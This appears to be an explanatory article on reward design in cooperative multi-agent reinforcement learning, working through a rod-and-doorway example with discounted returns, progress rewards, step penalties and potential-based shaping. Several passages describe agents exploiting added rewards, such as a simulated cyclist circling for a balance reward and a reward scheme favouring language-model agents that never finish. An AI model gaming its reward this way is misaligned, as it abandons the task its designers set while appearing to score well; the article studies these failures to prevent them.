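# Reward misspecification in cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning: why rewarding only steps toward the goal can fail to produce coordination

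## Cooperative learning agents, rewards and the task of carrying an object together

Cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error to maximise a shared reward. The agents may be robots, vehicles or characters in a simulation. A designer writes a rule that assigns numerical rewards to events, and the agents, whose movements are not programmed, adjust their behaviour to collect more reward. If the task is to deliver a load, the designer will usually reward delivery, or each step that brings the load nearer to its destination. Teams trained this way often fail to coordinate, and researchers disagree about why.

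### One agent

An agent acts in a sequence of time steps. At each step its surroundings are in some *state* (where everything is and how it is moving), the agent picks an *action*, and it receives a number, the *reward*. Its *policy* is the rule by which it picks: for every state, an action or a set of probabilities over actions. One run from start to finish is an *episode*. The agent's aim is to maximise the *return*, which is the sum of the rewards over the episode, with later rewards counting for less:

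G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.95, a reward of 10 that arrives on the eighth step adds 0.95⁷ × 10, or about 7.0, to the return. With γ = 0, only the next reward counts. With any larger γ, an action that earns no immediate reward can still be the right one because it makes later rewards possible.

The agent does not know in advance which actions lead where, so it has to *explore*, which means trying actions that do not look best at the time. Q-learning, a standard method, keeps an estimate of the return that follows each action in each state. After every step it moves that estimate towards the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. Knowledge of a reward therefore spreads backwards one step at a time from where the agent found it, and a reward given at the goal cannot affect the estimates until the agent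 has reached the goal.

### Several agents, one reward

The usual model of a team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, writes it as

⟨I, S, {Aᵢ}, T, R, {Oᵢ}, O, H, γ⟩

I is the set of agents, S the set of states and Aᵢ the set of actions open to agent i. T gives the probability of each next state after all the agents act. R is the reward, a single number for the whole team that depends on the state and all the agents' actions. Oᵢ is the set of observations that agent i can receive, O gives their probabilities, and H is the number of steps in an episode. Each agent sees only its own part of the scene and acts on what it has seen and done so far. A solution is a *joint policy*, one policy for each agent. According to Amato, in the most common arrangement,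 agents are trained centrally with access to all the information in a simulator, and afterwards each agent acts on its own observations.

Finding the best joint policy is hard even for tiny problems. Over four steps, an agent with five actions and two possible observations has 5¹⁵ policies, or about 30 billion. A pair of such agents has nearly 10²¹ joint policies. Practical methods avoid searching through them one by one, but they have no general guarantee of finding the best. The problem becomes much simpler if every agent can see the full state.

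A common reward does not ensure that the agents settle on the best joint policy. Suppose two robots stand at the ends of a heavy table, and each can lift or do nothing. The team earns 10 if both lift and 0 if neither does. If only one lifts, the table tips and the team loses 1. Lifting together is an *equilibrium*, a set of policies from which no single agent gains by changing its own. Doing nothing together is also an equilibrium, since a robot that lifts alone lowers the team's reward from 0 to −1. The team can stay there indefinitely, even though it would earn 10 if both robots started lifting at once.

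### Rewards that pay only for the goal

A *terminal reward*, or sparse reward, arrives only when the team completes the task. *Stop Wandering, Find the Keys* (2024) includes one such test task, called Pass. Two agents start in the left half of a 30 by 30 grid and must both reach the right half through a door that opens only while an agent stands on a switch. The reward is 1 when both agents are in the right-hand room and 0 otherwise. *Cooperative Exploration for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the same layout with one switch in each room, so one agent must hold the door open for its partner, who must then hold it open from the other side. Neither agent receives an immediate reward for waiting. The 2021 paper also has a second version of its tasks, which adds a reward of 0.1 the first time an agent enters certain checkpoint regions. This is a simple case of *reward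 shaping*, adding rewards for intermediate steps to guide learning.

A *progress reward* is given at each step that brings the agent or the object closer to the goal. For a carried load, the designer might measure the distance from the load to its target and reward every reduction. A *goal-only reward* consists of a terminal reward, a progress reward or both, and gives no reward for any other useful step.

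Such a scheme gives no immediate reward for some useful steps. A *preparatory move*, such as turning a sofa before a doorway or walking away from a door to reach its switch, brings the goal no closer at first, but later progress depends on it. A *coordinating move* helps only if a partner takes a matching action. In Push-Box, another task in *Stop Wandering, Find the Keys*, two agents can move a box only by pushing in the same direction at the same time. An action can be both. In Pass, standing on the switch opens the door for the partner, but this helps only if the partner walks through.

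Leaving a step unrewarded is not necessarily a mistake. The return covers the whole episode, so a large enough reward at the end may make the earlier unrewarded steps worthwhile. If a team still skips those steps, someone has to work out whether the reward or the learning is the cause.

### A wrong reward or a failure to learn

*Reward misspecification* means that the behaviour with the highest return differs from what the designer wanted. In a *learning failure*, the wanted behaviour has the highest return, but the agents do not find it. A stronger learning algorithm may fix a learning failure, but under a misspecified reward it will only lead the agents to the unwanted behaviour more reliably.

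In *Q-Learning Lab*, Jueng (2026) describes a single agent on a 5 by 5 grid. The agent starts in one corner, receives 10 for reaching the opposite corner and loses 0.1 for each step. Falling into a pit ends the episode and normally loses the agent 10. Jueng changed the pit's reward to +5 and trained the agent ten times with Q-learning. It ended in a pit every time, apparently because it was rewarded for falling in.

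The arithmetic does not support that reading. With γ = 0.95, the nearest pit is four steps away and returns about 4.0, while the goal is eight steps away and returns 6.38. The best policy under the altered reward still walks to the goal, but the agent missed it because it kept falling into a pit before it could discover anything better. Jueng then raised the pit's reward from +5 to +20. The agent again chose the pit in all ten runs, but the pit now returned 16.86 and was the best choice under the reward as written. Pit-seeking is therefore a learning failure when the pit's reward is below 7.774 and a result of reward misspecification when it is above that. Jueng admits to having at first misread the +5 case as a fault in the reward.

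Calculating the best policy separated the cases, because Jueng could compare it with the learned policy. The calculation takes moments on a grid of 25 cells, but most teams have too many possible joint policies for it to be practical. Researchers then have to rely on less direct evidence, such as whether a better learning method succeeds under the same reward.

Other papers make much the same distinction. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) stresses that with a misspecified reward the agent may be able to reach the desired outcome, but optimising the reward does not lead there. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) uses the term "reward-result gap" for a mismatch between the reward an agent receives and the one it appears to pursue, which can arise even when the reward is correct. The causes it lists include insufficient exploration, but also rewards that are "too sparse" or "poorly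 shaped", which blurs the distinction. A reward for delivery alone may rank every policy correctly and still be very hard to learn from. A designer could fairly call that a bad reward, but on the strict definition it is a learning failure, even if the easiest fix is to change the reward. The case of the two robots that never lift their table is also a learning failure, since lifting together earns the most reward.

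### The rod and the doorway

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Robot Cooperative Object Transportation Using Decentralized Deep Reinforcement Learning*, devised a task that isolates a preparatory move. They modelled two people carrying a large piece of furniture out through a narrow door as two wheeled robots joined by a solid rod. The room is a square, 10 by 10 in the simulation's units, and its only exit is a doorway in the south wall, 2 wide and 1 deep. The rod is 2 long, with a robot of radius 0.25 at each end.

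The rod is 2 long, the same as the width of the doorway. When it is parallel to the south wall, the robots stick out by 0.25 at each end, so the whole assembly is 2.5 across and cannot pass. When the rod is end-on to the doorway, the assembly is only as wide as one robot, 0.5, which leaves 1.5 to spare. At an angle θ to the wall, the assembly is 2 cos θ + 0.5 wide, which drops to 2 when θ is about 41 degrees. A pair that arrives with the rod parallel to the wall must therefore turn it at least that far before driving straight through.

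When the robots turn the rod about its midpoint, the midpoint stays in place. If the pair is squarely in front of the doorway, the turn brings one robot nearer to the exit and takes the other farther away. The turn also requires coordination, because the two ends have to move in opposite directions. Each robot has four actions (forward or backward, each to the left or right) and can sense the position and motion of the rod and of both robots. Each therefore knows where the load is but has to anticipate what its partner will do next. Zhang and colleagues rewarded the robots for getting the rod out and penalised them for collisions and for time taken.

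Researchers still use tasks of this kind. In *Dual-Quadruped Collaborative Transportation in Narrow Environments via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), two four-legged robots must adjust their formation to pass through a gate 1.5 metres wide and 0.8 metres deep.

Carrying an object together is a good test of coordination because neither agent can move the load alone. In *Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems Using Cognitive and Machine Models*, Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez (2023) use a grid on which two agents grip an item from its left and right sides. The item moves only if both choose the same direction. Each agent can choose one of four directions or stand still, so if both choose at random, the item moves at most 16% of the time (4 of 25 combinations). The agents receive a positive reward only when they deliver the item, which often takes thousands of steps while they are exploring.

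*Cooperative Grasping and Transportation using Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Ternary Force Representation* (Bernard-Tiong, Tsurumine and colleagues, 2024) describes two simulated robots trained to pick up a 72-centimetre bar and carry it to a target. In one version, the robots learned only from the direction in which the forces at their grippers changed. They could carry the bar some way, but their actions did not match and they often dropped it, leaving it an average of 56 centimetres from the target. In another version, the robots still acted on direction alone, but during training the component that judged their actions also received the size of the force changes. The average error fell to 5 centimetres. The two versions differed in the information available during training, not in the rewards, which points to a learning failure in the first version.

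Obstacles often block the direct route to the goal, and a load may not fit through gaps that its carriers can. Ron, Pinkoviezky and colleagues (2018), in *Bi-stability in cooperative transport by ants in the presence of obstacles*, studied ants taking food to their nest past a barrier with one narrow opening, which single ants could get through but the load could not. Newly arrived ants kept orienting the load towards the nest. In the mathematical model of this process, the load can end up swinging back and forth along the barrier. A reward for straight-line progress towards the goal gives robots a similar incentive to move towards the barrier.

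### Five views

The proposed remedies rest on different diagnoses of such failures. One is to reward the preparatory steps, as Bernard-Tiong and colleagues do with separate rewards for reaching, grasping and lifting. Others would reward only the goal and improve the agents' search until they find their own way to it. Some researchers think the main problem is *credit assignment*, working out whose action produced a reward, and would reward each agent for its own contribution. Another approach leaves the rewards unchanged and gives the agents a better way to choose their actions together. Still others think people are poor at writing rewards by hand, and that rewards should be learned from data or generated by another system.

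## What goal-only rewards pay for a preparatory move

Critics often complain that goal-only rewards give a team no incentive to turn its load. Whether this is true depends on the whole return, which can be calculated by hand for a small version of the rod task.

The rod starts crosswise, with its middle on a row of cells, five cells from the goal and three from the doorway. When both robots drive forward, it advances one cell. Four joint turning moves line it up with the doorway, but none of them brings it closer to the goal. If the rod is still crosswise when it reaches the doorway, it jams in the frame and the episode ends. We assume for now that the robots always act together, so any fault must lie in the reward.

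### Progress rewards and discounting

Suppose the team earns 1 for each cell it gains. If it charges straight ahead, it gains three cells and jams, for a return of

1 + γ + γ²

If it turns first, it earns nothing for four steps and then gains all five cells:

γ⁴(1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴)

With γ = 0.99, charging returns 2.97 and turning first returns 4.71. With γ = 0.8, charging returns 2.44 and turning first returns 1.38. The two returns are equal when γ is about 0.90. The turning moves carry no penalty, but they delay every later reward by four steps. That delay multiplies the rewards by 0.96 when γ is 0.99 and by 0.41 when γ is 0.8. At the lower γ, the rewards for two extra cells are too small to make up for the loss.

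The team can also drive two cells, turn just in front of the doorway, and then drive the last three cells, for a return of 1 + γ + γ⁶(1 + γ + γ²). This takes the same nine steps as turning first but collects two of the rewards before the turn, so its return is higher for every γ between 0 and 1.

| γ | Charge ahead and jam | Turn at the start | Turn at the doorway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.97 | 4.71 | 4.79 |
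| 0.90 | 2.71 | 2.69 | 3.34 |
| 0.80 | 2.44 | 1.38 | 2.44 |
| 0.75 | 2.31 | 0.97 | 2.16 |

With this option, the break-even γ falls to about 0.80, where charging ahead is better by less than 0.001. At γ = 0.75, jamming the rod is clearly the best policy, so the reward is misspecified. If the team has to turn the rod at the start because there is no space to swing it near the doorway, the reward is misspecified at any γ below 0.90.

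A discount factor of about 0.75 per move can come from a γ close to 1, because γ applies to each time step and robots take many time steps per second. The four-legged robots in *Prepare to Turn* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) receive 50 commands a second. If each move in the rod example took half a second at that rate, it would span 25 time steps, and a γ of 0.99 per step would come to 0.99²⁵, or 0.78, per move. Jamming the rod would then be the best policy.

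Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Robo-Dopamine*, explain why discounting has this effect. Write Φ for the progress made so far, and reward each step with the change in Φ. Over an episode of unlimited length, the return is

(1 − γ)(Φ₁ + γΦ₂ + γ²Φ₃ + …) − Φ₀

A discounted progress reward therefore favors spending time at a high level of progress. A team that goes straight ahead holds three cells of progress from the third step onwards, since a jammed rod keeps its progress for good, while a team that turns at the start spends four steps at zero. Tan and colleagues instead used potential-based shaping, which corrects the rewards for discounting so that the best policies stay the same. On three real-world manipulation tasks, their robots succeeded 85.0% of the time with this correction and 41.3% without it. Without it, the robots tended to reach a "good-enough" state and stay there. Tan and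 colleagues conclude that plain progress rewards encourage agents to stagnate instead of finishing. In the rod example, that holds only when γ is low enough. At 0.99 per move, finishing still earns clearly more than stagnating.

### Delivery rewards and the cost of time

Now suppose the team earns 1 for delivery and nothing for progress. Turning and delivering takes nine steps and returns γ⁸, while charging ahead returns 0. At γ = 0.8, γ⁸ is only 0.17, but it is greater than 0 for every γ above 0, so the best policy always delivers the rod. But no step before the ninth earns anything, so the team must deliver the rod by chance before it can learn from the reward.

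A delivery bonus can also correct a progress reward. At γ = 0.75, the discounted return from jamming is 0.15 higher than from the best delivery. Discounting reduces the bonus, which arrives on the ninth step, to a tenth of its value, so it has to exceed about 1.5 to make delivery the better choice.

Designers often add a small penalty for every step to discourage dawdling. Suppose the reward for delivery is 1, the penalty per step is 0.01, γ is 0.99 and the episode lasts at most 100 steps. Delivering returns 0.84, jamming returns −0.03 and wandering until time runs out returns −0.63. The best policy still delivers, but a team that has not yet learned to deliver does much better by jamming the rod at once than by wandering. If every failed attempt to deliver uses all 100 steps, trying beats jamming on average only if the team succeeds more than 41% of the time. With a step penalty above about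 0.16, jamming beats even flawless delivery, so the problem is no longer a learning failure but a misspecified reward.

*Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) describes the same effect in simulated movement tasks, where an agent that receives only negative rewards may benefit from ending the episode as early as possible. The paper suggests either penalizing early endings or giving an "alive bonus" for every step on which the episode continues.

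*Simulating, Fast and Slow* (2024) gives a rule for the size of such a penalty. Its policy receives a penalty of 1 each time it calls a computationally demanding simulator, up to a limit of L calls. If an episode ends without reaching the target, the policy receives an additional penalty equal to the number of unused calls plus 1. The total penalty for a failure is therefore always L + 1, which is more than the maximum of L for a success. Under the same rule, a jammed team would be penalized for all the steps it had avoided.

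Rewarding an agent for every step of a continuing episode carries the opposite risk. *Scalable Multi-Human Cooperative Manipulation via Commander-Executor Coordination* (2026) trains simulated humanoids to carry objects together. An agent could keep collecting its reward for walking while staying near the object and never starting to carry it. The designers added a reward for starting the carrying phase and ended episodes early when an agent made less than 0.2 metres of progress.

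Step penalties cause less trouble when an agent cannot escape them by failing. In MountainCar, a standard test task, an underpowered car has to back up one slope to gain enough speed to climb the other. Apart from a time limit, only reaching the goal ends the episode. *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* (2026) trained an agent on an extended version with a reward of −1 per step. This gave the agent feedback on every move, and random restarts, the paper's aid to exploration, made little difference. A step penalty can thus help an agent learn a preparatory move without rewarding the move itself.

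### Ways of counting progress

Designers also have to decide how to reward moves that take the load away from the goal. Suppose the team drives two cells, finds no room to turn, backs up one cell, turns there and drives the remaining four. The table compares three ways of rewarding this detour, where d is the distance to the goal.

| Reward for each step | Backing up | Regaining the cell | Return at γ = 0.99 | Return at γ = 0.8 |
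|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed progress: previous d − new d | −1 | +1 | 4.68 | 1.78 |
| Positive-only progress: the same, but never below 0 | 0 | +1 | 5.66 | 2.42 |
| New closest distance: reduction below the smallest d so far | 0 | 0 | 4.73 | 2.21 |

Charging ahead and jamming returns 2.97 at γ = 0.99 and 2.44 at γ = 0.8 under all three.

Signed progress penalizes a retreat but gives back an equal reward when the team regains the ground. Without discounting, the rewards add up to the starting distance minus the final distance, so every delivery earns 5 however long the detour, and every jam earns 3. With discounting, the reward for regaining the ground is worth less than the penalty because it comes later. This form is common in current work. In *Moving Out* (2025), which studies people and AI agents moving objects together, an agent holding an object receives a reward of 20 times the reduction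 in its distance from the goal region and a penalty for each time step.

Moving back and forth earns nothing under signed progress, but agents may still do it. According to *Think before Go* (2026), navigating agents can fall into short oscillations even with an added penalty for each step. The object-inspection agent in *Sight Over Site* (2025) often rotated in place until time ran out, so its designers added a term that discourages staying in one position. The same term could hurt the rod team, because the rod also stays in one position when it turns about its midpoint.

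Positive-only progress removes the penalty for retreating. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) uses it for a robot arm that must reach past pillars, on the grounds that it is compatible with detours. But by itself, it lets an agent collect the same reward repeatedly. If the rod team moves one cell forward and one cell back forever, its return is 1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …, or 1/(1 − γ²). At γ = 0.99 that is about 50, more than ten times the return from delivering the rod. A delivery bonus would have to be about 50 to make delivery as rewarding. The robot arm also receives a penalty equal to its distance from the goal at every step, which makes moving back and forth less rewarding but restores the incentive to end a hopeless episode early.

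If the team is rewarded only when it gets closer to the goal than it has been before, it can't be rewarded twice for covering the same ground. *GLST* (2026) uses this rule to reduce oscillation in a robot that walks to a series of goals. In *Fiatlux* (2026), a simulated humanoid climbs a ladder and changes a light bulb. Most stages use signed progress, but the climbing reward counts each new centimetre of height only once. The disadvantage is that after a retreat, the team gets no reward until it beats its old record. The agents also need to know that record, because without it they can't predict whether the same move from the same position will be rewarded.

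*APEX* (2026), which trains humanoid robots to climb onto high platforms, goes further and penalises every step that fails to beat the best position so far. This rule is meant to give frequent feedback without encouraging the robot to rush. Used alone in the rod task, it would penalise the team for each of its four turning moves. A team that rushed ahead would beat its best position on every step and jam without a penalty, so jamming would be the best policy at every γ above 0.

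### When there is no incentive to turn

The complaint about missing incentives is therefore true of the immediate reward, since none of these schemes rewards a turning move when the team makes it. It is true of the whole return only for some rewards and discount factors. With a terminal reward and no step cost, turning gives the higher return at every γ above 0. With signed progress, it does so only when γ is above the break-even point, which is 0.80 or 0.90 in the rod example, depending on where the team can turn.

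### Why a team may still stop short

A team in training cannot yet carry out the best policy reliably. Under the progress reward with γ = 0.99, a team standing just in front of the doorway with its rod crosswise earns 1 for certain by driving on. Turning and then delivering is worth 2.85, but if a failed attempt earns nothing, turning is the better choice only when the team succeeds more than 35% of the time. A delivery bonus of 10 lowers that threshold to about 8%.

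Even a bonus that ranks every success above every failure does not entirely remove this problem. *Tev* (2026) trains language-model agents on long tasks with a reward of 1 for completion plus up to 0.25 for partial progress. An agent that always stops just short of finishing scores close to 0.25. One that finishes 19% of its tasks and makes no progress on the rest scores 0.24, so the reward favours the agent that never finishes. According to the paper, such reversals can occur only when the agents' success rates differ by less than 20 percentage points.

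Trott, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *Keeping Your Distance*, showed that a distance reward can trap a single agent. In most of their experiments, the agent received a reward of 1 at the end of the episode if it had reached the goal, and otherwise minus its remaining distance. Because they applied no discounting, reaching the goal always gave the highest reward, and a detour did not reduce it. In a maze of 10 by 10 squares, agents trained with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used learning algorithm, never reached the goal in any of five runs and settled in a corridor at the top of the maze. PPO also failed when a simulated four-legged "ant" had to go round a wall in a U-shaped maze.

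Agents can learn to avoid a necessary action even when the task requires no detour. In another task, the agent had to reproduce a pattern on a 13 by 13 grid by switching cells on. An untrained agent mostly switched on the wrong cells, which increased the distance from the target pattern, so it soon stopped switching cells at all. In a Minecraft building task, agents learned within about 1,000 episodes never to place a block. A rod team could likewise learn to avoid turning if its early attempts to turn usually ended in collisions.

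Trott and colleagues freed their agents from these traps with a method called Sibling Rivalry. It makes two attempts with the same policy from the same start and rewards each for ending away from where the other ended. When one attempt ends closer to the goal without reaching it, the method usually excludes that attempt from learning. Sibling Rivalry solved the maze in all five runs with the same distance measure and the same best outcome, so the original failures were failures of learning. Removing the distance reward was not enough. Of two methods that learned from the terminal reward alone, one reached the goal in only one of the five runs and the other did no better. In the longest U-shaped mazes, Sibling Rivalry worked well only with a carefully chosen setting.

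Jiang and Qin (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Goal-Distance Gradient*, found that an agent in a grid of four rooms usually headed straight for the goal and hit a wall. They proposed measuring distance by the number of moves still needed. By this measure, the rod starts nine moves from its goal and each turning move reduces that distance by one, so a progress reward would cover turning as well as driving. But the designer would have to know how many moves remained, which is hard before someone has solved the task. Jiang and Qin had the agent learn an estimate during training.

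In a later example, *Into My Arms* (Miller, Almheiri and colleagues, 2026) describes training a simulated humanoid robot to lift a ball from a table and put it into a raised box 2.5 metres away. When rewarded for reducing the distance between ball and goal, the robot learned to lift and carry the ball but got stuck at the side of the box, because the direction that increased the reward fastest led into the wall. It succeeded when the researchers instead rewarded progress along a rough path up and over the wall. Miller and colleagues say the robot could not explore its way around the obstacle, which suggests a learning failure that the new reward fixed. The experiment does not establish that stopping at the wall had the highest return under the old reward.

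Some failures are only partial. You and colleagues trained simulated four-legged robots to run through a series of five goals with sharp turns between them. With signed progress and a single bonus for each goal, the robots fell in 3.47% of episodes. They fell in 0.49% under a reward that continued for every goal already reached, so that slowing down to prepare for a turn lost them less reward. Average completion times were almost the same. The researchers suggest that rewarding immediate progress can conflict with preparing for the next turn. Their result rests on three training runs per reward, and fall rates varied widely between the runs with signed progress. The robots trained with signed progress still completed 96.5% of their courses.

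Distance rewards can also work better. *What Matters in RL-Based Methods for Object-Goal Navigation?* (2025) compared a distance reward with a success reward combined with a step penalty, in a task where an agent searches for a particular object. The distance reward raised the success rate by 0.8% and a measure of path efficiency by 2.5%.

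## The view that preparatory steps should be rewarded

Many designers respond to such failures by also rewarding the steps that a goal-only reward leaves out, such as reaching the object, gripping it, lining it up and sharing its weight. They usually know what these steps are, since a team must grip a table, for example, before carrying it. A team that earns a reward for each step does not have to discover the whole sequence by chance.

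Rewarding each step can greatly reduce the number of attempts a team needs to learn a task. Suppose a delivery takes four steps in a row, and an untrained team gets each one right one time in ten. If only the completed delivery earns a reward, the team will get one about once in 10,000 attempts. If every step earns a reward, the team needs about ten attempts to find the first step and, once it has learned that, about ten more to find the second. It finds all four in about 40 attempts, plus the practice it needs to perform each one reliably.

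*SAT-MARL* (Ritz, Phan and colleagues, 2020) compared two reward schemes in a simulated factory. Four agents each carried an item around a 5 by 5 grid of machines, and each item needed four processing tasks. One scheme gave an agent 5 for a finished item, and the other gave it 1 for each completed task. Both subtracted 0.1 per time step. Training converged only with the reward for tasks. Finishing an item earns more than leaving it unfinished under either scheme, so this was a learning failure, and rewarding each task fixed it. The factory is an easy case because each task can earn its reward only once, whereas an agent rewarded for standing beside a table or holding it could keep earning that reward indefinitely without delivering the table.

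### Rewards for carrying a table

Lionar and Lee (2026), in *TeamHOI*, trained simulated humanoids to carry a table of 50 to 70 kilograms in teams of two to eight. The agents start 8 metres from the table. They have to walk to it, spread out around it, lift it, carry it to a target 3 to 10 metres away and put it down. At each time step, an agent can earn these rewards:

| What earns the reward | Most it can add per step |
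|---|---|
| Standing about 30 centimetres from the table's edge | 0.2 |
| Walking towards the table at 1.5 to 2.5 metres per second | 0.4 |
| Facing the table while the team is evenly spread around it | 0.2 |
| Good team formation | 0.6 |
| Hands ready to lift, in a good formation | 0.7 |
| Both hands touching the edge | 0.7 |
| Edge raised to carrying height, in a good formation | 0.7 |
| Table close to its target | 1.0 |
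| Agent farthest from the target facing towards it | 0.4 |
| Putting the table down and letting go | 1.0 |

The first seven rewards are for preparation and add up to at most 3.5 per step. The other three add up to 2.4.

Two scores measure the formation. One compares the angles between neighbouring agents with even spacing, which is 90 degrees for four agents. The other, coverage, joins the agents' positions along the table's edge into a polygon and measures how far it extends from the table's centre along the two main axes. Coverage can be zero when all the agents crowd onto one side. Lionar and Lee multiply the rewards for hand position and lifting by coverage, so an agent with perfectly placed hands may earn nothing for them until its teammates move round the table. An individual reward can therefore encourage a move that helps the agents coordinate.

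The whole team's transport reward is zero unless every agent has both hands within 4 centimetres of the table's edge. With all hands in place, the reward rises from about 0.00007 when the table is 8 metres from its target to 0.26 at 3 metres and 0.86 at 1 metre. Lionar and Lee switched off the transport, facing and put-down rewards for the first day and a half of training, so the agents learned to walk up to the table, take hold of it and lift it before they could earn anything for moving it.

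The trained teams brought the table to within 3 centimetres of the target in 99.1% of episodes with two agents and 97.5% with eight. These figures do not show how much each reward contributed. Lionar and Lee removed only one preparatory reward, coverage, and kept the reward for even spacing. Without the coverage reward, the table often spun too much midway through training. The team's movement later stabilised, but the agents walked with an unnatural diagonal step. Lionar and Lee give no success rates for this comparison, so it is evidence that the coverage reward improved how the agents carried the table, but not that they needed it to deliver the table.

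Lionar and Lee also adapted an earlier system for comparison. Its agents went to assigned gripping points and needed no formation reward. With eight agents, the best version of this system delivered the table in 61.5% of episodes. A good formation was evidently not enough to ensure delivery, but these agents also received no information about their teammates, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the rewards.

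### Rewards for sharing a load

Sayed, Burgard and Kaiser (2026), in *Shape Formation for the Cooperative Transportation of Arbitrary Objects*, made preparation a separate task. Small wheeled robots drive under an object that hovers above them and spread out so that each would bear an equal share of its weight. The task ends once they are in position, before they transport the object.

Each robot's reward has four parts:

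- **Position.** Outside the object's outline, a robot earns 0.1 times the distance by which it approaches. Underneath, it earns 0.1 per step. (The printed formula has the opposite sign and would reward driving away, but the accompanying text makes the intention clear.)
- **Collisions.** A collision costs 0.5.
- **Load sharing.** The simulator works out how much weight each robot would bear, given the robots' positions and the object's centre of mass. An even split earns 2 per step.
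- **Success.** Each robot earns 5 when all of them are underneath and the split is close enough to even.

The load-sharing reward for n robots is

2 × (1 / (√n × ‖L‖))¹⁰

where L lists the robots' shares of the weight and ‖L‖ is the square root of the sum of their squares. The power of 10 makes the reward drop quickly as the split becomes uneven. If three robots bear 50%, 25% and 25% of the weight, it is 1.1, and if one robot bears everything, it is 0.008. No robot can balance the load alone, since each share depends on where the others stand. A robot that has already found a place underneath may have to move again when a teammate arrives.

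The trained robots had the largest advantage over simpler methods in small teams. With off-centre loads and no obstacles, three trained robots succeeded in 90% of runs, against 14% for a method that spreads robots evenly under the object and ignores its mass. With 20 robots, the rates were 97% and 96%. Objects with holes were harder, and three robots balanced them in 74% of runs. Sayed and colleagues did not train a version without the load-sharing reward, so it is unclear whether the success reward alone would have been enough.

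### Agents that pursue the added reward

The main objection to such rewards is that agents may pursue them for their own sake. In the standard example, from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a target and gave it an additional reward on the way. According to Devlin's *Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Knowledge-Based, Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2013), this reward was for staying balanced. The agent earned more by riding in circles than by riding to the target, which it never reached. A reward for heading towards the target, with no penalty for turning away, would have the same weakness, as positive-only progress does in the rod task.

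The designer had added the reward to make learning easier. If circling did have the highest return, the addition had made the reward misspecified.

The table carriers could try something similar by lifting the table and standing still, but they have little reason to, because most of the preparatory rewards continue while they carry it and reaching the target adds as much as 1.4 per step. The load-sharing robots also have a strong incentive to finish. Three robots that settle for a split of 50%, 25% and 25% earn about 1.2 each per step, while a perfectly balanced team earns 7.1. Both designs depend on the relative sizes of these rewards, which the designers had to choose. If the success reward were much smaller, a reward of 0.1 per step for sitting under the object would give the robots a strong incentive to stay there without finishing the task.

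### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations*, proposed a form of additional reward that rules out this problem. The designer gives every state s a score Φ(s), its *potential*. A step from state s to state s′ then earns an additional

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

With γ close to 1, moving to a state with a higher potential earns a reward, and moving back costs about the same amount.

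To see what an agent can gain from this in total, consider an episode that passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_T. The discounted sum of the additional rewards is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … + γᵀ⁻¹[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_T₋₁)]

The first bracket contributes γΦ(s₁), and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so they cancel. The potential of every other intermediate state cancels in the same way. This is a *telescoping sum*, and only its two ends remain:

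γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the designer sets Φ to zero wherever an episode can end, the total is −Φ(s₀). This depends only on the starting state, which the agent's policy cannot change, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount and the best policy remains the same.

In the rod task, let Φ be minus the distance to the goal, and zero once the episode ends. The rod starts five cells away, so Φ(s₀) is −5 and the total should be 5 on any path. The table shows a check of this for γ = 0.8.

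| Step | Charge ahead: reward | Discounted | Turn at the start: reward | Discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 1.80 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.28 | 1.0 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 3.0 (jams) | 1.92 | 1.0 | 0.64 |
| 4 | | | 1.0 | 0.51 |
| 5 | | | 1.8 | 0.74 |
| 6 | | | 1.6 | 0.52 |
| 7 | | | 1.4 | 0.37 |
| 8 | | | 1.2 | 0.25 |
| 9 | | | 1.0 (delivers) | 0.17 |
| Total | | 5.00 | | 5.00 |

Each of the four turning moves earns 0.8 × (−5) + 5 = 1, although the rod comes no closer to the goal. These rewards exactly offset the delay that turning causes. A delivery reward of 1 then adds 0.17 to the return from turning and nothing to the return from jamming, so the delivery reward alone determines which is better. Under the plain progress reward, jamming was better at this γ.

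The two schemes are closely related. Signed progress is also the new Φ minus the old one, but it leaves out γ and does not reset Φ at the end. Ritz and colleagues also left out γ, using a discount factor of 1 in their shaping but 0.95 in most of their training. They judged the practical effect negligible in their factory. In the rod task at γ = 0.75, leaving out γ makes jamming the best policy even with a delivery reward of 1.

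Resetting Φ at the end of the episode matters just as much. Suppose Φ counts the cells gained, from 0 to 5, and is not reset. At γ = 0.8, the shaping total is 1.54 (0.8³ × 3) for jamming and 0.67 (0.8⁹ × 5) for turning first and delivering. The delivery reward adds only 0.17, so jamming still earns more.

### Scoring alignment

A potential based on distance gives only a weak signal to turn when γ is high. At γ = 0.99, the first forward move earns 1.04 and a turning move earns 0.05. The designer can strengthen the signal by including alignment in Φ. For example, Φ could be minus the number of cells and turning moves remaining, the distance measure that Jiang and Qin proposed. Φ would then start at −9, and the first move would earn 1.08 whether the team turned the rod or drove forward. The designer could score grip in the same way, by subtracting 1 for each robot that has not taken hold.

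The shaping reward now totals 9 on every path. A team that turned its rod back and forth forever would collect as much of it as a team that delivered the rod. For the same reason, a cyclist could not gain by riding in circles.

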